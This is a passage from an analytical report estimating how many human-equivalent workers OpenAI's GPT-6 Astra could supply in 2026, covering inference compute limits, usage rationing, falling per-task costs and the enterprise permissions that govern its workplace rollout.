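One copy does not necessarily equal one worker in this sense. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, assumes that each copy writes 40 tokens a second, or about 3.5 million a day running nonstop. Such a copy does the work of about four people if a human working day takes 800,000 tokens, but less than half of one person's work if it takes 8 million.

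### What limits each number

The supply of tokens depends first on how fast the chips can calculate. For each token, a model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter it uses. The research group Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, which would mean 100 to 600 billion operations.

Memory is often a tighter limit than calculation speed. Before a chip can work out the next token, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes time however fast the chip calculates. Developers serve many users together so that the chip can use one fetch of the weights to produce the next token for all of them. But the chip must also fetch a separate store of intermediate results for each user, and this store grows with the length of the text the model is working on.

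Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled how input length affects the total output of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, adding users raised total output until there were about 870. Output stopped rising at about 130 users when inputs were 25,000 tokens long.

Longer inputs greatly reduce the number of tokens a whole fleet can produce. Epoch AI calculated that all the newest-generation Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second with the shorter inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input per request. An AI worker whose input has to include a large program or a legal case is closer to the second figure. OpenAI's prices are consistent with this. Engadget reports that Astra requests with more than 272,000 input tokens cost twice as much per input token and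 one and a half times as much per output token.

Chips also fall short of their rated speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real tests, it found that chips reached 65% of their rated speed for arithmetic and 30% for memory. In its 2025 estimate for OpenAI, it more cautiously assumed that inference used 5 to 30% of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

Task difficulty limits the second number in the formula. Models reason in tokens before they answer, and hard problems take far more of them. Altman said in October that one mathematical problem had taken about $10 million of computing, according to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, that would buy 200 billion tokens. If a working day takes 8 million tokens, this is equivalent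 to 25,000 working days, or about a century of one person's work. The same chips could therefore run many copies on routine tasks but very few on research at that level.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily supply of tokens in two ways. The first assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Allowing for poor utilisation, these could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus 25% for the API, that made 20 trillion tokens. The combined estimate had a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

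Epoch AI put the speed of human thought at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This estimate assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, which may be wrong in either direction. For translation, GPT-5 needed far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but for programming it needed many more. Epoch AI therefore also used tests by METR, in which GPT-5 typically spent 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

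Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the calculation gives an order of magnitude at best. The software figure also assumes that a day's work takes the same amount of computing as eight separate one-hour tasks, but a model on a long job has to keep more text in context and may have to correct earlier mistakes.

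The 7 million figure covers only tasks that the model can do. GPT-5 could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that it failed at however many tokens it used. An AGI could do far more of these tasks, so the estimate would be closer to the number of employees it could replace.

Even then, 7 million workers would be a small fraction of the world's workforce of several billion, but more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million. The leading AI companies together have only about 10,000 staff.

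### The same sum with newer figures

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tokens Astra can produce, but we can rerun the calculation as an illustration, using newer estimates of the company's hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of total computing at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million). About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference. The company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 amount. If its capacity also triples during 2026 at a steady rate, OpenAI had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents when it launched Astra, with half of them, 1.8 million, for inference.

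Altman's cost estimate allows a rough check. He said building and running a gigawatt of computing for five years costs $70 billion, or $14 billion a year. At that rate, $50 billion pays for about 3.6 gigawatts for a year. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, and if it tripled that over the next year, its average would be about 3.5 gigawatts.

Astra also takes more computing per token than GPT-5. The last column of the table assumes five times as much, because Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens and GPT-5's costs $10.

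| | GPT-5 in 2025 | Same model, September 2026 chips | Model five times heavier, September 2026 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents for inference | 480,000 | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 72 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Workers, from thinking speed | 80 million | 300 million | 60 million |
| Workers, from software tasks | 2.4–24 million | 9–90 million | 1.8–18 million |

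On these assumptions, OpenAI had nearly four times as many chips for inference as in the 2025 estimate but could run a slightly smaller workforce, because the better model's need for more computing outweighed the growth in chips. Price is a weak guide to computing, though, because OpenAI may be earning more on each token. Astra may also need fewer tokens per task. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* says that Astra on a low reasoning setting can outperform the smaller Sol on a high setting. On the other hand, the table gives every inference chip to Astra, while OpenAI has around a billion users to serve, mostly with smaller models.

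Newer token counts are harder to use because they mix the text models read with the text they write. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second by the spring of 2026, or about 100 trillion a day, but Epoch AI thinks only about a ninth of that may be output. Figures from Meta are more helpful. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day. That is within the range for a human working day, so an employee who uses AI heavily may already use about as much chip capacity as one human-equivalent AI worker would.

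### Why other estimates differ so much

Forecasts from 2024 estimated that the first AGI could do the work of anywhere from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human professionals. Most divide the available computing power by the amount one worker needs, so their results depend on what they assume about those two quantities.

The lowest figures tend to be based on the human brain, which is commonly estimated to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If an AI worker needs as much, the 10²⁵ operations a day in Epoch AI's estimate would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own figure, but that figure, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. Part of the gap comes from the units, because the brain calculation assumes each worker runs day and night. Counted in eight-hour days, the same chips would support about 350,000 workers.

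Most of the remaining gap comes from the assumption that human-level work needs as much computation as the brain uses. At the speed of human thought, GPT-5 would write about eight tokens a second, which takes between 1 and 5 trillion operations each second, at least 200 times less than the brain figure. Today's models evidently do some human tasks with very little computation, but an AGI might need much more to do all of them.

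Other estimates start from the chips that trained the model. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model that Meta trained on about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with this model, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second, so the training cluster could run 1.2 million copies. The post assumes that the same ratio would hold for an AGI. Critics mostly questioned how much a million copies would achieve, since identical copies may share the same blind spots and large groups of AI agents had so far gained little intelligence from working together. The author replied that any improvement to one copy can be passed to all the others at once, which no human workforce can match.

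Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a much larger estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He wrote that the computing used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. This depends on how much computing the training takes. If each copy needed as much computing as a human brain, running 300 million of them for a year would take about 10³¹ operations. Training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵, so training the first AGI would have to take several hundred thousand times more for the estimate to hold. If training takes much less than that, the number of copies falls in proportion, unless each copy also needs less computing to run.

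Inefficiency can shrink any of these numbers. If a model needs 1,000 tokens where a person would need one, the same chips support a workforce a thousand times smaller. The first AGI may well be this inefficient, since a company could reach the threshold early by letting a slightly weaker model think for a very long time.

### Speed, customers and research

A developer can run fewer copies at a higher speed. If fewer users share a rack, each gets tokens faster, but the rack produces fewer in total. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Fast mode uses up a customer's allowance 2.5 times as quickly as the standard speed, and Ultrafast, which only the $500 plan includes, uses it 8 times as quickly. If those rates reflect the hardware involved, one Ultrafast job takes the place of eight standard ones. The extra speed can still be worthwhile when each step of a task depends on the last,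 because adding more slow copies doesn't help with such work. The 200,000 copies in *AI 2027* work at 30 times human speed for much the same reason.

Customers also compete with research for computing power. OpenAI split its computing power evenly between the two in 2025, after a year in which research and training took the larger share. Giving customers everything would at most double the number of copies, and OpenAI would have to stop developing its next model. Reserving some copies for research takes much less computing power. One per cent of Epoch AI's 7 million would be 70,000 workers, about seven times the combined staff of the leading AI companies. So a developer can use an AGI heavily for its own work and customers will barely notice, although the experiments those workers design would also need chips.

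### How OpenAI rationed Astra

OpenAI began to save capacity before the launch. On 25 August it restored five-hour usage limits for Plus subscribers in Work and Codex, having dropped them after the release of GPT-5.6, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026). Astra's own limits at launch varied widely by plan:

| Plan | Work and Codex, estimated messages per five hours | Ordinary chat window |
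|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | None | None |
| Plus | 5–45 | None |
| Business Standard | 5–45 | 15 a month |
| Pro, $100 | 25–225 | 50 a week |
| Pro, $200 | 100–900 | 200 a week |

The ranges are wide because a user may request a short answer in one message and an hour of programming in the next. OpenAI allows Plus subscribers 350 to 3,000 messages with the small GPT-6 Luna in the same five hours, about 70 times as many as with Astra. That helps explain why free users later got Luna. If a billion people each sent Astra five messages a day at 4,000 tokens apiece, they would need 20 trillion tokens, more than the 14 trillion in the illustration above.

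The limits did not hold demand down for long. On 10 September, a week after the launch, OpenAI paused sales of new $200 subscriptions. Sottiaux said this was because the plan put the most strain on the company's systems (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). That may be because, as the table shows, the $200 plan offered four times as much Astra in Work and Codex as the $100 plan for twice the price. OpenAI had also paused sign-ups for Plus in November 2023.

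Heavy users can take up a large share of a fleet. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (June 2026) reported that the top user's consumption rose a millionfold over about six years, from 100,000 tokens a month to roughly 100 billion.

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* that Astra also had no EU data zone. Companies that must keep their data on servers inside the European Union therefore could not easily use it, whatever they were willing to pay.

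The $200 plan went back on sale on 30 September with about half its previous allowance (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). OpenAI argued that cheaper models and the end of the five-hour cap would make up for the cut. Existing subscribers were to lose half their allowance from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). But by November OpenAI had cancelled that reduction, restored the full allowance for new $200 subscribers, doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans, and left Plus unchanged. Capacity had evidently become less scarce within about two months, though OpenAI has not explained how much of the change came from new chips, more efficient software or weaker demand.

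### How soon more chips arrive

The quickest way to add hardware is to rent chips that already exist. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was using 1.74 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* argues that the top companies have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown because others hold so much of it. A company with an AGI could probably outbid most other customers, since each chip would earn it a professional's wages. Existing contracts would slow it down, and once it had rented most of what was available, it could grow only as fast as factories produced new chips.

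New chips take time to come into use even when a building is ready for them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start running six weeks to six months after Nvidia records their sale. The 400,000 chips that Huang mentioned after Astra's launch would add about 1 million H100-equivalents if they are Nvidia GB200s, each of which equals about 2.5 H100s. That is more than half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

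Data centres take much longer, because they need land, buildings and a power supply before any chips arrive. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that in August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company. Osmonbekov lists agreements for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of custom chips designed with Broadcom, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2026. These figures shouldn't be added together, because the leased campus may house some of the same chips. Some plans may also be less firm than they sound, as Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived* mentions reports that OpenAI and Nvidia never formally signed their $100 billion partnership.

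Parts suppliers are also a bottleneck. The memory maker Micron has already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year, and Coherent, which makes optical components, has filled nearly all its capacity for 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Altman says that manufacturers are wary of expanding because they remember losing money after building too many factories. He has also warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few AI companies.

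Money may eventually matter more than parts. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity each year, it would have about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027. At Altman's figure of $70 billion per gigawatt, building and running that much for five years would cost $1.2 trillion. He hopes that robots will one day build data centres and cut the price to about $20 billion per gigawatt, but that won't lower costs in the months after a launch.

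Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year at a fixed model size, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold. The comparison is loose, because much of the growth in use may come from small models, but it suggests that rationing of the largest models will continue.

At OpenAI's rate of growth, a developer would have about 30% more chips three months after a launch and about 70% more after six. Better software can add as much capacity within weeks, because engineers can install it on every chip the developer already has.

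## How fast does the model become cheaper to run?

Software that gets more tokens out of the same chips also makes each token cheaper to produce, but customers don't necessarily pay less. The developer's own cost is what it spends on chips, power and upkeep to serve the model, and companies seldom disclose it. The price per token is what the developer charges. It is a poor guide to the price of a finished piece of work, which also depends on the number of tokens per task, meaning how much the model reads and writes before the work is done.

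### Expensive tokens, cheaper work

OpenAI lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol ($4 and $20). According to CloudZero, Brockman told reporters at the launch that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should judge the price of a completed task. He had a commercial interest in saying this, but he was right for some kinds of work.

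Artificial Analysis found that Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol on programming tasks for agents, but only about 10% fewer on general tests, as MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Pricing and Access* reports. The example below uses made-up token counts with those ratios and leaves out input:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Programming task | 300,000 tokens, $6.00 | 100,000 tokens, $5.00 |
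| General question | 30,000 tokens, $0.60 | 27,000 tokens, $1.35 |

Astra costs a sixth less than Sol for the programming and more than twice as much for the question. Artificial Analysis estimates smaller differences, with Astra costing about the same for programming and roughly 75% more for general tasks. Its estimates differ partly because real tasks include input, and the firm may also have used Sol's price from before a discount in August.

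Models with the same price per token can also differ a lot in what they cost to use. Anthropic charges the same $10 and $50 rates for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as OpenAI does for Astra, and the restricted Mythos 5 costs no more than Fable 5. Yet Artificial Analysis, which Willison quotes, found that Astra matched Fable 5's score on a coding task at less than half the cost.

Competition can lower prices even when the developer's costs stay the same. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, a reasoning model already on sale, by 80%. Until then Google had been selling a model of similar performance for much less, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a cut comes from lower running costs and how much from a smaller profit margin.

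### Savings that need no new model

According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the company had made GPT-5.6 cheaper to serve about a month after its first customers got it. Much of the work went into kernels, the code that carries out the model's arithmetic on a chip. To reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels to do some steps in advance, skip others and run more steps at the same time. These and other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving the model by 20%.

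OpenAI also tuned batching, which serves many users from one fetch of the model's weights. The best settings differ for long and short inputs, and engineers used to rely on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. Sol now analyses real traffic, tries out settings for each type of work, and looks for better ways to spread requests across the hardware. OpenAI says this "dramatically" reduced costs but gives no figure.

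Caching matters most for agents. An agent may send the model 30 requests during one job, each repeating the instructions and everything that has happened so far. The developer can store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and charge less when it reuses them. Suppose each of 30 requests to Astra contains the same 100,000 tokens. Without a cache, that input would cost $30. With a cache, it would cost $4.15. The first request would cost $1.25, because OpenAI charges a quarter extra for storing the results, and the other 29 would cost $2.90 in total, at $1 per million tokens. The saving depends on the repeated text staying exactly the same, so OpenAI's agent software adds new messages only at the end.

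The software around a model can change both its score and its cost. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a run that cost $19,000 with OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. With the test's default software, Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000.

Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to draft text and the large one to check it. The small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps them up to the first mistake, then supplies the next token itself. If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the small model makes *k* guesses, a pass yields on average:

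> (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a) tokens

If a draft model guesses four tokens ahead and each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted, the main model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The real saving is smaller, because drafting and checking also take computing. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model and made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

Engineers can also store the weights less precisely, which is called quantization. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each but half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the chips have a quarter as much data to fetch. Rounding the weights too much makes the model worse. The investment firm a16z lists quantization among the causes of past price falls but is unsure how much further it can go.

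A developer can introduce any of these savings within weeks because none of them requires retraining the model. If the two gains OpenAI measured multiply, they lower the cost per token by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20% (OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026)). Three weeks later it cut Sol's input price by a fifth and its output price by a third, in a promotion that was to last until at least 21 November (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026)). The measured savings would roughly justify the cut to Sol, but the cut to Luna is far larger, so OpenAI either had big savings that it didn't quantify or accepted a smaller margin.

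### Savings that need training or new chips

Reducing tokens per task usually takes more training. OpenAI rewards its models for finishing a task and for doing so directly. The effect is large over several generations. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting got the same score with 5 million, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which recounts an Epoch AI finding. Customers didn't get that saving until the new model was released.

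Distillation also requires training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains the idea using AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program chose each move by running its model thousands of times to search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the model to predict what the search would have chosen. Without search, the retrained model played better than the earlier version had, though not quite as well as the earlier version with search. In the same way, a developer can have a large language model work through problems at great expense, then train a small one on the answers.

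OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*, OpenAI said it trained them with methods similar to Astra's and credited their lower prices to better caching and inference. It didn't say whether it distilled them from Astra. Nineteen days is a short time to train, test and launch two models, so the work probably began before Astra went on sale. A developer that uses its best model internally for some months before release can have a cheaper version almost ready by launch day.

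New chips lower the cost per token, but they replace old ones over months. A developer may also use them to run the model faster. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed (OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026)). Customers with urgent work may value that more than a discount. In July OpenAI was already charging double for Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed.

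### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of ability falls. It chose several scores on each of six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each one. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 could beat its science score for 12 cents per million. The fitted trend for that score is a 40-fold fall each year. Across all the scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

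The 900-fold yearly rate is somewhat doubtful. The steepest trend in Epoch AI's data seems to run from GPT-4o, at $7.50 in May 2024, to Phi 4 seven months later. That is roughly a 60-fold drop, and converting it to a yearly rate assumes that prices would have kept falling at the same speed for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. It also measured prices per token, so a cheap model that needs ten times as many tokens looks cheaper in the study than it is to use.

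Studies of the cost of finished work find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024. It also notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on using more expensive models.

The prices of whole classes of model fall even more slowly, because the models in each class keep getting better and customers receive part of the gain as quality rather than as lower prices. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price per token halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

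In July 2026 OpenAI said that Luna performed about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. That is about a 17-fold fall in a year, well within the older range. The estimate comes from the company selling the model, but it uses the right measure, the cost of a whole task.

If the cost of running a newly released model fell tenfold a year, a given task would be about 44% cheaper after three months and 68% cheaper after six. If the cost fell 40-fold a year, the task would be about 60% cheaper after three months.

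### Why some tasks get cheaper faster

Small models catch up sooner on some abilities than on others. Phi 4 beat GPT-4 on the science questions, but Epoch AI's data don't include it among the models that matched GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A likely reason is that a small model can learn to reason through a problem but has fewer parameters for storing facts. The cheapest model to match GPT-4 on MMLU was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 18 cents, in February 2025.

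Long tasks also leave more room for savings. A model that answers a simple question in 200 tokens can't cut much, while an agent that works on a program for hours may take wrong turns, repeat tests and reread files. Better training removes some of that waste, and caching lowers the cost of rereading. This would explain why Astra saved so many tokens on programming and so few on general questions.

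How fast the cost falls also depends on which score is chosen as the target. The first model to reach a difficult score is often inefficient, so the first cost reductions are large. Years later, when many cheap models reach that score easily, further reductions are small.

### What Astra's abilities cost by November

OpenAI's prices per million tokens changed several times in the months around the launch:

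| Model | Date in 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5 | $0.50 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional | 21 August | $4 | $0.40 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Mid-November | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

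GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after Astra. OpenAI says it matches Astra on DeepSWE, a test of difficult programming in real projects, at about a fifth of the cost (Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*). Costs can't keep falling at that rate, which would compound to a several-billion-fold drop in a year. A developer can move customers from a large model to a small one only once per generation, so the next saving has to come from another source.

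The price of GPT-6.2 Astra fell by only 20%, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it cost less than a third as much per task as the original Astra on two benchmarks, one for professional work and one for science, and scored higher on both. Lower token prices alone can't explain that, so the new model must have used far fewer tokens or much more cached input, which became 60% cheaper. In the earlier example of 30 requests, the input bill would drop from $4.15 to $2.16. On GDPval v2, a test of long office projects, the new model used only 22% fewer output tokens, which, combined with the 20% price cut, would lower the output bill by about 38%.

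GPT-6.2 Sol went further on some tests, coming within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming benchmark at a fifth of the cost and outscoring the original Astra on a test of everyday tasks at a seventh of the cost. OpenAI chose which benchmarks to advertise, so these are probably among the best cases. Even so, they suggest that by mid-November, much of the ordinary work Astra could do in September cost at least two-thirds less. Anthropic's models may have become cheaper too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Sol And Luna* links to a report that Claude Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 at 40% lower cost.

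### Ord's argument about the first human-level systems

The price of a given result can fall even as the price of the best available result rises. Developers can make a model more capable by using more computing power to train it or more inference on each problem. Ord argues that if most progress comes from inference, the first human-level systems will be scarce and expensive.

Ord starts from Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a model can run "millions" of copies of it. If the developer reaches human level by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and each task costs up to 100 times more. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training (10⁰·⁷), so 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the training (10¹·⁴). A developer that can't afford a much bigger training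 run may well use more inference instead.

If such a system costs more than the people it could replace, few companies will use it at first. Ord sees an advantage in this, since researchers could study the system and show it to political leaders before it transformed the economy. Extra inference helps most with long, methodical tasks and with answers that a computer can check. Customers with more money could also buy better answers.

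Ord later examined METR's tests of software agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it, to get an hourly rate he could compare with about $120 for a human engineer. The agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, but far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, where it failed about half the time. Ord warned that the comparison covered few models and that the figures for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

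For routine work, Astra's prices don't fit his prediction. If a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million output tokens, as METR's tests of GPT-5 implied, a day of Astra's output cost $40 to $400 at launch, compared with $960 for eight hours of the engineer's time. Input tokens would add to Astra's cost, but probably not enough to close the gap at the lower end. The costs are much closer on tasks near the limit of Astra's ability, where a day would cost $360 to $3,600 if its hourly cost rises as steeply as GPT-5's did, about ninefold.

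The evidence from mathematics is mixed. At the start of August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the "total number of tokens needed" at roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. That seems to cover all ten problems, or about $200 each. However, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took the figure as a limit for each proof, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) also reported about $2,000 per problem. Either amount is far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take.

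The true cost was higher because the figure leaves out failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. He added that it hadn't spent much on each problem and could push inference much further.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved a Millennium Prize Problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)). The work took about 88 hours, with about 10,000 agents running at once by the final stage. OpenAI's researchers put the computing cost in the millions of dollars, roughly 1,000 times what they had spent on earlier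 mathematical results (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days*). Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

Ord's argument therefore describes the hardest research better than it describes office work. Even at $15 million, the proof was cheap for a result that mathematicians had sought for generations, but few universities could pay for an attempt like this, especially one that might fail. Limited computing capacity is less of an obstacle for OpenAI. If it could produce 14 trillion Astra tokens a day, as one rough calculation for September suggests, 300 billion tokens would be about 2% of a day's output, though the internal model may need more computing per token.

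How long the model stays expensive depends on where developers spend the extra inference. Ord's prediction is based on the assumption that they spend most of it on serving customers. He also considers the alternative, in which they use expensive reasoning to produce training material for the next model, as AlphaGo Zero did with its search. The developer then bears most of the cost during training, and customers get much of the ability at an ordinary price. GPT-6.1 Sol's result on DeepSWE, 26 days after Astra's launch, looks more like the second case. For that kind of programming work, people would have had less than a month to study the first human-level system while it was still too expensive to spread.

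## How quickly does the model enter products and workplaces?

Falling costs make a model affordable, but an employer still has to give it access to company systems before it can do much of anyone's job. The employer must decide which files and programs the model may open and what it may do without asking. OpenAI offered Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex, where a model can carry out whole tasks, but left it off by default for large companies. Over the next three months, OpenAI gave those companies more ways to connect Astra to their work and to restrict it.

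### What a company has to allow

When an employee pastes text into a chat window and copies out the answer, the main risks are that she reveals something confidential or trusts a wrong answer. An agent that works inside the company's software can also delete a file or email the wrong client, so OpenAI divided access into permissions that the company's account administrator can grant one at a time.

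The first permission is for the model itself. Since late August, administrators have been able to choose which models each role in the company may use, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). A company could give its finance department Astra and keep everyone else on a cheaper model.

The model also needs connections to business programs, which OpenAI packages as plugins. OpenAI launched plugins for Oracle Analytics, Microsoft's Power BI, the travel service Navan and the tax software Avalara alongside Astra. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes installation and access to the underlying program as separate controls, so installing a plugin doesn't open the data behind it. A hospital that wants the model to read patient records in Epic, a widely used records system, has to configure the connection, have each user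 sign in, and confirm that its legal agreement covers patient data. Even then, the model can read only the charts the user is already allowed to see, and it can't change them.

Astra can also operate ordinary programs through the screen, as a person does, so controlling plugins isn't enough. On launch day OpenAI added rules that let administrators allow or block particular websites and desktop programs and restrict uploads and downloads. A company can also require a person's approval before any consequential action. OpenAI reported that in its hardest simulated business situations, Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as sharing a dashboard too widely, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement didn't include the absolute rate, which a company would need to decide how many approvals it can drop.

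OpenAI's defaults for large companies varied with the risk:

| Date in 2026 | What large companies could use | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | ChatGPT Work | On |
| 25 August | Tasks that start when an email, a Slack message or a code change arrives | Off |
| Early September | Astra | Off |
| 17 September | ChatGPT inside Microsoft Word | On from 1 October |
| 29 September | Dots, the always-on agents | Off, then on from 2 December |

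OpenAI's quick replacement of its own tools also gave careful customers a reason to wait. Many customers had built custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. In September OpenAI announced that it would retire these on 11 December in favour of plugins, with two more months for companies that had an approved deferral. It advised companies to test the replacements and review who could use them.

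### Agents that keep running

In April OpenAI gave business customers shared agents for repeatable team workflows, described in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). Dots, released on 29 September, take on continuing responsibilities for one person or an organisation. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything".

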